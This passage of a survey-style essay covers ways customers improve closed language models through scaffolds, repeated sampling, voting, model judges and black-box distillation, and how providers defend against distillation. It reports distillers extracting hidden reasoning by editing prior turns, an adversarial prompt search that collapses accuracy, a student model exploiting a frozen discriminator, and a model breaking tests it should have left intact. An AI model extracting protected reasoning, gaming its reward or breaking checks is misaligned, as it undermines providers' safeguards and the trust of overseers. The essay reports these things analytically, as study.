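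The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio reported in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with the adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
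|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best score in each | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, in the Strands scaffold | 30.2% | 99.95% |

The last row comes from Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold that is not tied to OpenAI's models. None of these runs changed any weights. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with about $26,100 for its best standard run.

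### Where text access runs out

API customers can use OpenAI's two settings only because OpenAI offers them. Customers never see the models' private reasoning, and a scaffold can keep it between requests only by using a newer API that stores it. Customers can trim an old test log, as Lewis did, but cannot find and remove a mistaken conclusion in hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning also weakens prompt optimisers. GEPA's critic learns from the model's reasoning, and when that is hidden, it has only the visible answer, the tool calls and the score.

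Prompts and scaffolds may also suit one model but not another. GEPA prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini directly. The mathematics examples that helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transferred less well. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that it was supposed to leave working. This happened in 26% of chains under mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% under the other scaffolds. Customers therefore have to retest their old prompts when a provider replaces a model.

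Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that would lower the score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, to a plain instruction for competition mathematics. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction without filling in an answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, and ordinary edits rarely do so much harm.

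Text may also fail to supply an ability the model lacks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested this by running each task up to 128 times and comparing the single-attempt success rate with the share of tasks solved at least once. If a better scaffold raises only the single-attempt rate, it has made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do.

On LawBench's criminal-charge task, an optimised scaffold put GPT-OSS-20B about 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B on a single attempt. After 64 attempts, the smaller model had solved 56 of the 100 cases and the larger one 60. The smaller model had solved 53 with its original scaffold. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others, so most of the new scaffold's advantage came from solving the same cases more often.

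A scaffold can help more when the model lacks information. One question in the two-document benchmark was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the right person, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

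A larger model still did better on that benchmark's hard questions. After 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B with an optimised scaffold had solved 73.2% of them, and Qwen3-32B with the plain scaffold had solved 78.1%. These scores match 30 and 32 out of 41, so the gap may be only two questions. However, all 40 scaffolds from one search stayed below the larger model at every number of attempts, and a new search focused on hard questions did not raise the 73.2%.

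Kim and colleagues also found that some apparent gains were only changes of format. With strict matching against the answer key, the 32B model scored below the 8B model because it wrote full sentences such as "Marcy Playground was formed first." The order reversed when they switched to a scorer that accepted these answers. A customer who optimises a prompt against a strict scorer may therefore mainly be changing how the model phrases its answers.

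### Training a small model to advise a closed one

A customer who cannot train the closed model can train a different model to write its prompts. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a small "advisor" model that reads each input and writes advice for that input. GEPA instead produces a single prompt that is used for all inputs.

Training uses reinforcement learning. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for a practice task, and the scaffold adds each one to a request to the closed model. A scoring program rates the closed model's answers, and the training software updates the advisor's weights to make the advice that led to good answers more likely. Only the advisor's weights change, so the customer can use the closed model through a chat endpoint. The customer must hold the advisor's weights or rent a service that trains them.

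Every practice attempt requires a call to the advised model, which becomes expensive with a strong closed one. The method therefore lets the customer train the advisor alongside a small, cheap model and then move it to a stronger one without further training. This relies on both models responding to advice in similar ways, and the retrieval results show that they may not. The advice reaches the closed model as ordinary text, so it is probably better at supplying a missing hint or reminder than a missing ability. The trained advisor has to run before every request, which adds a short delay, and its advice makes each prompt a little longer.

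## Sampling many answers and choosing among them

Kim, Seo and colleagues ran each task up to 128 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. To benefit from repeated attempts, a customer also has to find the successful one. Collecting attempts is easy, since sending the same request several times produces different replies, but most of the gain depends on how the customer chooses among them.

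### Best-of-n with a perfect checker

Best-of-n means sampling n answers, scoring each one and keeping the answer with the highest score. Suppose the scorer never makes a mistake and the model answers a question correctly with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one of n answers is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, all ten attempts fail about 3% of the time, so the customer gets a right answer about 97% of the time. If the checker runs after every attempt and the customer stops at the first success, the customer makes 3.2 attempts on average.

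The formula applies to one question at a time, and a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. A model could score 30% by having a 59% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 1% chance on the other half. With a perfect checker, ten attempts per question would raise its score to 55%, and a hundred would raise it to 82%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in small open models attempting 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the formula, but the average rose far more slowly because some problems had success rates close to zero.

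Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, had Qwen3.6-35B write five programs for each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. The first program was right on 72.3% of tasks. At least one of the five was right on 84.1%, compared with the 99.8% expected if every task had the same 72.3% success rate.

### How the checker limits the gain

Hu then chose among the same five programs in several ways. The counts come from 2,888 results, or about 960 tasks repeated three times.

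| How the program was chosen | Tasks solved | Wrong first program swapped for a right one | Right first program swapped for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first program | 72.3% | – | – |
| Judged by a smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 |
| Judged by a model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 |
| Tests published with the task | 80.5% | 235 | 0 |
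| Perfect checker | 84.1% | 339 | 0 |

The published tests agreed with the official verdict on 93% of programs, and the model-written tests on 53%. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, either no model-written tests existed or no program passed them, so the selector fell back on the first program. This fallback kept the selector from doing much harm, but also limited how much it helped. The judges found more of the correct programs but also rejected many that were already correct.

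Hu treats the result for published tests as an upper limit, because some of those tests may overlap with the official ones. Many real tasks have no tests. A customer with a good test suite, a proof checker or a simulator can choose among sampled answers much more easily than one who wants a better legal memo.

### Majority voting

If nothing can check the answers, the customer can take the most common one, a method that researchers also call self-consistency. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability 0.6. Over five answers, the right option wins with three, four or five votes:

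10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68

If the model is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five independent answers is right with probability 0.32. Voting therefore makes a model that is usually right more reliable and a model that is usually wrong less reliable. Accuracy also rises slowly with more votes. According to *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), a model that is right 60% of the time needs about 40 votes to reach 90%.

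Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model's mistakes are scattered, voting can pick the right answer even when the model is right only 30% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early result in which voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics.

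In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens a recent reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, takes to reach the plateau, which is the score that voting approaches as the number of samples grows.

| Benchmark | One answer | Voting plateau | Tokens per problem for 75% of the gain | Tokens per problem for 99% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
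| FrontierScience-Olympiad (science) | 33.8% | 50.0% | 45,000 | 2.5 million |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 58.9% | 76.0% | 364,000 | 1.8 million |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.9% | 90.0% | 56,000 | 189,000 |

These gains of 11 to 17 points came without any checker, but the gain varies a lot from model to model. On the science benchmark, voting raised Nemotron3-30B's score from 29.5% to 49.3%, but Ministral3-14B's only from 9.1% to 14.2%.

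Voting can also lower a score. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurt small models on most hard science problems. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) explains that taking fewer samples does not help, because the most common answer is still wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that Qwen3.6-35B gave the same answer all five times in 87.5% of cases. Voting lowered the score by 1.7 points, and even a perfect checker would have added only 3.0 points.

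Results also depend on how answers are compared. On hard mathematics problems, Hu gained 4.7 points over ordinary voting by using software that counts mathematically equivalent answers as the same vote. Model judges did worse than ordinary voting on those problems.

### Why ten votes are worth less than ten

Repeated answers to one question are independent draws. Across a whole benchmark, however, they tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two votes, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth:

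N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated samples from one model. At that correlation, ten votes reduce the noise in the vote count only as much as 1.2 independent votes would, and no number of votes can do better than 1.25 independent ones. These figures do not directly predict accuracy. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of voting equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

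### Models as judges

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a best-of-n checker can find a right answer that appears only once, which a vote would discard. When no program can check the answers, the usual substitute is another model prompted to score or compare them.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, sampled several answers and chose among them using closed models. GPT-5.5 attempted each command-line task in TerminalBench-2 five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the attempts in pairs to choose one. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have raised it to 92.1%. On a set of simulated medical-records tasks, the same method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

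Each task took as many as 240 judgments in addition to five full agent runs. The five attempts form ten pairs, and the judge scored each pair eight times on each of three criteria.

LLM judges are worse at choosing among answers than ordinary evaluations suggest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gave a judge four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Its scores partly reflected which prompts tend to get good replies, which doesn't help it choose between replies to the same prompt. It also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two replies per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21%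 to 61%.

More samples can still help on open-ended tasks. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge's pick beat a single reply by 7.8 points on average with four samples and 17.2 points with forty. Another language model graded the final replies, so part of this gain may come from the two models rating the same kinds of replies highly.

### Combining several providers' models

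A customer can also send the question to models from different companies and choose an answer by vote or by asking a judge, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers. No method of choosing among the models' answers can score higher than the share of questions that at least one model gets right. On a set of mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6%, and at least one of the 67 was right on 94.8%.

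That ceiling depends on whether the questions are multiple-choice. At least one model answered each multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond question correctly, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were 10 that no model got right. With four options and dozens of models, some model will often be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a mixture of models look more promising than it is.

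Ordinary voting usually fell far short of the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Groups of similarly accurate models did better, and three of their answers beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, so by the earlier formula three of their votes are worth 1.6 independent ones, compared with 1.2 for three samples from one model.

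On questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this to shared misconceptions, because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) fitted a statistical model to 174,384 votes from 28 models and showed that shared errors leave a minimum error rate that extra voters cannot remove.

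Better ways of choosing among answers recover some of the loss. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) describes a rule for combining several models' answers, which scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher than voting among samples from the best single model. Kwok and colleagues used a judge to choose among one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5 alone and 84.4% for a perfect judge.

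A router can instead choose one model before any model answers, which avoids paying for several replies. Chen's trained router scored 90.6%, barely above the best single model's 90.1%. When Chen used a language model as the router, it sent every question to the best single model.

### What token probabilities add

All of these methods can work through ordinary chat endpoints because they need only sampled text. Voting uses only the final answers, so it works even when the provider hides the reasoning trace. Kwok and colleagues built a program called TurboAgent that sits between a coding agent and the provider, sends each request several times and passes on the best reply. Neither the agent nor the model has to change. Combining models token by token, however, requires each model's next-token distribution.

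Where an API returns logprobs, the customer can use them to weight the votes. If two uncertain answers of "A" have weights of 0.2 each and one confident answer of "B" has a weight of 0.5, B wins. In the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time, giving right answers twice the weight of wrong ones would cut the votes needed for 90% accuracy from 40 to fewer than 10, according to *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. This assumes the model is more confident when it is right.

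Confidence measures are often a poor guide to which of a model's answers is right. Iwase and colleagues tested how well several of them separate right from wrong answers to the same question, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-OSS-120B, the measures based on token probabilities scored between about 0.53 and 0.57 on the science benchmark, and up to 0.73 on the mathematics competitions. With Ministral3-14B they all scored below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence scores than its right ones.

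*When Self-Consistency Backfires* gives one reason. By the time the model wrote its answer, after pages of working, it assigned the next token a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. How the probabilities are used also matters. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), weighting 256 votes by certainty gave 79.6% accuracy, while picking the single most certain answer gave 73.9%.

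Judge models may benefit more from token probabilities. A judge that assigns a 5 with 90% probability to one program and 60% to another will usually write "5" for both, but the probabilities show the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared one pair of attempts 100 times on a five-point scale. Its written scores tied 88 times and favoured the better attempt 12 times. Averages computed from its token probabilities never tied, and on a 20-point scale they favoured the better attempt 77 times.

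GPT-5.5 does not return logprobs, so Kwok and colleagues passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used that model's probabilities instead. This method ranked the better attempt first in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, which seem to count as failures. If so, breaking the ties at random would have raised its result to about 80.4%, so in this test the probabilities may have done little more than break ties.

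Iwase and colleagues' own method, prefix consistency, needs no probabilities. It cuts off the model's reasoning three-quarters of the way through, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. On the science benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B repeated right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. Across models and benchmarks, the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to match the voting plateau. It has to cut and continue the raw reasoning trace, which closed providers usually hide, so it mainly suits open-weight models.

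### Paying per sample or running a held model

With an API, the cost grows with every sample. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, getting 75% of the voting gain on the science benchmark would cost $0.45 per problem, and getting 99% would cost $25. Checking the answers adds to the cost. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier averaged 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, while one answer from Qwen3-14B took 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. For the price of one check, the customer could buy 8 more answers counting only output tokens, or 19 counting input and output tokens together.

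A user who holds the weights pays for the machine instead of the tokens. Suppose a server costs $4 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second. If it is always busy, a million tokens cost about $1.11. If it is busy a tenth of the time, they cost about $11, slightly more than the assumed API price. Repeated sampling helps keep the server busy because the server can generate many answers at once. However, the held model may need more samples to match the API model. Hosting companies also sell access to open-weight models by the token, so users can get cheap samples without running their own server.

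Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) argue in *From Small to Large* that small open-weight models suit hospitals, which often cannot send patient records to an outside provider. Such models fit on hardware that a hospital already owns and cost far less per query at high volume. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not measure that saving, since they ran every model through a hosted service. On their medical exam questions, the smaller models scored 8.7 points below the larger ones from the same providers, and a hospital would have to make up that difference with cheap extra samples.

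## Distillation: training a model you hold on another model's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The user needs only API access to the teacher, but training changes the student's weights, so the user must hold those weights or rent a service that trains them. For example, a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside provider can still send invented cases, collect a strong model's answers and train its own small model on them.

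AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and they have full access to the teacher's weights and activations. An outsider gets only what the teacher's API returns, which limits the choice of training loss.

### Three losses

In the toy example, the teacher gives "hot", "on" and "blue" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as the next word after "The kettle is". Suppose the student gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30.

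If the teacher returns its whole next-token distribution, the user can train the student to match it. Writing p for the teacher's probability of a token and q for the student's, the loss is

sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same and is 0.13 here. The slope of this loss with respect to each student logit is q − p, which gives −0.17, −0.04 and 0.21, so a training step raises the logit for "hot", slightly raises the one for "on" and lowers the one for "blue". Both models must also split text into the same tokens, or their lists of probabilities will not line up.

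If the teacher returns only text, the user fine-tunes the student on that text. When the teacher writes "hot", the loss is −log q("hot"), or 0.69, and the slopes are −0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. This example lowers the student's probability of "on", although the teacher would write "on" about one time in four. Over many samples the slopes average out to q − p, so with unlimited text this loss leads to the same student as the first one. With limited text, it is a noisier version of the first loss. *SODA* (2026) calls fine-tuning on the teacher's text the dominant approach for closed teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude.

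With either loss, the student usually trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that no training example covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the replies and the teacher score them. Each token in a reply gets a penalty of log(q / p), which in the toy example is −0.29 for "hot" and 1.20 for "blue". The average penalty over the student's own choices is the reverse KL divergence, which is 0.18 here.

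| Form of distillation | Loss | What the teacher must return |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting full probabilities | sum of p × log(p / q) | probability of every token |
| Fitting sampled text | −log q of each token the teacher wrote | text |
| On-policy, scored by probabilities | sum of q × log(q / p) | logprobs for text that the student wrote |

An ordinary chat endpoint supports only the middle row.

### On-policy training with a black-box teacher

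Since 2025, researchers have found ways to score the student's own replies using only the teacher's text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained an extra model, a discriminator, to tell the two models' replies apart:

1. Send 200,000 chat prompts to the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and save the replies.
2. Fine-tune the student on the replies for one pass, and train the discriminator on the same data.
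3. Have the student answer the prompts, and have the discriminator give each answer a score, D.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the student's high-scoring answers more likely.
5. Train the discriminator further, to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Repeat from step 3.

The discriminator's loss is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where D is the discriminator's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If both score the same, the loss is 0.69. The student's answers never go to the teacher, so the user pays for one teacher reply per prompt.

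Step 5 was essential. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 training steps and wrote replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

On a set of chat prompts graded by GPT-4o, the method raised Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the 51.7 of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Fine-tuning on the same text gave 50.6. The student started only 1.7 points behind, so this test barely separates the two models, and matching the teacher on it is weak evidence that the student had caught up on harder work. Human raters also preferred the new method, which won more than half the time in nearly all the comparisons and lost less than 30% of the time.

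In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher grades the student. For each problem, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then compares the two groups and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, giving more weight to those that matter most to the gap between the two models. It marks each student answer against each criterion without knowing which model wrote it. The answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

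One problem asked for a value of n that makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. There is none, because the expression is always odd. The rubric had five criteria, worth 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3 points. One answer factorised the expression correctly and reasoned coherently but missed the general argument, and scored 17 out of 22 (0.77). Another made up a derivation and guessed 337, and scored 5 (0.23) for stating a final answer. A judge asked for a single score gave them 0.70 and 0.55.

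Hong and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with an open-weight teacher so that they could also use its logits:

| Model or training method | What the teacher returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training (Qwen3-4B) | – | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | text | 17.3% |
| On-policy, scored by probabilities | logits | 32.8% |
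| A newer variant of the same | logits | 35.3% |
| On-policy, graded with rubrics | text | 45.9% |
| Teacher (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | – | 56.5% |

The text-only method scored about 10 points higher, even though the logits contain far more information. Hong and colleagues think that the teacher's probabilities favor answers that sound like the teacher. When they compared right and wrong answers from a fixed set, the rubric ranked the right one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The comparison covers one pair of models and one subject, where answers are clearly right or wrong, so it may not carry over to open-ended writing.

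Grading seems to matter more than the rubric. With GPT-5.2 as a black-box teacher, grading with rubrics raised the student from 24.2% to 65.0% on one competition, while a judge that gave a single score raised it to 62.5%. The discriminator method reached only 27.5%. Grading also needs far more calls to the teacher, with up to 96 verdicts per problem. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other substitutes for the teacher's probabilities, including written feedback and checks on whole chunks of text.

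### The teacher as task writer and judge

The teacher model can also write the training tasks. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for almost every job in training a small web-browsing agent. A language model generated 250 user personas. For each persona, Gemini explored six websites, including a forum, a shop and a code-hosting site, and wrote two tasks per visit with notes on what success would look like. Gemini then attempted the 3,000 tasks in fresh sessions without the notes. Finally, it judged the attempts using the notes and selected 2,322 as successful.

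Lù and Reddy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on these successes. Its success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks that other people wrote for the same kinds of sites. A model from the same family with three times as many weights also scored 41.5%, and the teacher scored 51.2%. On a business platform that was not in the training data, the student's success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. On longer tasks on that platform, the student succeeded only 9.7% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the teacher.

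A better teacher helped more than a larger dataset. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash produced more training steps than Gemini 3 Pro (22,707 versus 16,353), partly because Flash's failed attempts ran longer. The student trained on Flash's data still did substantially worse.

### What the student needs to see

The student gains much more from a teacher's working than from its final answers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH):

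| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Working from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Working from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Working from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Some of the jump on GSM8K probably doesn't reflect new ability. A score below 1% on school arithmetic before distillation suggests that the model was not working step by step, or not giving its answer in the required form, and a few thousand examples can teach both habits. On MATH, training on the working as well as the answers added only 1 to 5 points over training on the answers alone.

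The training data for Lù and Reddy's web agent included a short passage of reasoning, about 1,000 characters on average, before each action. They tested the parts of their method separately and found that the reasoning contributed measurably to the student's gain.

Closed providers usually replace the raw reasoning trace with a summary, but a student model can still learn from the summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a test that Anthropic published in October 2026. A student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. The student's score before training is needed to know how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI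 found a gap in the same direction on coding and defensive security tasks.

### How much distillation has gone on

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude's outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs for this purpose. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

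Anthropic reported that, besides collecting answers, distillers use Claude to write training tasks in bulk, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, which provides rewards for reinforcement learning.

The NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

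Parts of this account are hard to follow. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Even if DeepSeek used them for later versions of its models, that would not fit the stated period. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download.

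At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a separate operation, active since early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators manipulated their own exchanges with the models to make them output the reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or reach stored conversations.

Some commentators doubt that distillation matters as much as these accounts suggest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February report, treats the size of the performance benefit as the core question. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions.

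The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the published counts cannot settle this because volume is a poor guide to effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are on the scale of the 200,000 replies that Chi and colleagues collected for one academic experiment, and 2,322 good demonstrations were enough to add 10 points to a web agent's score. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of a main training run, since even GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, but they could be a large share of the data for post-training. The direct test would be to train the same large model with and without the American data, but the closest experiments used student models far smaller than the strongest Chinese models.

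Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that Chinese progress does not show that the limits are failing, because much of that progress depends on American models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warned that companies have released distilled models without comparable safeguards, which could lead to serious harm in biology and cybersecurity.

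### Altering the teacher's output

One defence is to make the teacher's text less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the replies sent to suspected distillers. Allouah and colleagues tested two methods that alter a teacher's reasoning as the teacher generates it. Antidistillation sampling, an earlier method, steers the teacher away from tokens that would help a small model standing in for the student to learn. Their own method, Product-of-Experts, needs less compute. It raises the teacher's and the stand-in's token probabilities to powers that set the weight of each model, then multiplies them.

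Giving the toy student a weight of 65% changes the teacher's probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.57, 0.22 and 0.20. The defended teacher would describe the kettle as blue about twice as often, so the protection would make its answers worse for ordinary users too.

Allouah and colleagues then trained students on GSM8K in two ways. Ordinary training treats all the teacher's replies equally, while weighted training gives more weight to those that most improve the student on held-out problems.

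| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, ordinary training | Student, weighted training | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against a student that picks its examples well, both defences lowered the teacher's score by at least 5 points and the student's by only 5 to 7. Another published defence, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is generated, had cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% without lowering the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues found in the released data that this defence had worked by removing nearly all the reasoning, shortening the median trace from 240 words to 2.

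### Hiding the reasoning

The large providers have mainly tried to hide their models' raw reasoning from customers. The customer's software has to send earlier reasoning back with each request, so Anthropic returns it in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer can store but not read. Distillers found they could get Claude to reveal what the blocks contained by editing the earlier conversation.

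In response, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the reasoning and continues if the developer has opted in to that. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, which stops distillers from moving their transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

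O'Shei describes how OpenAI's API also drops reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, and how its classifiers (small models that flag suspicious text) scan tool calls for leaked reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes combining such checks with model training and action against whole campaigns. Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, and the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

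Both companies report large effects from their defenses. Anthropic has early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The figure can include only extraction that Anthropic detects. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short Chinese news item. If 0.9% is the chance per attempt and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Bans and limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as much as the low rate.

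### The cost to ordinary developers

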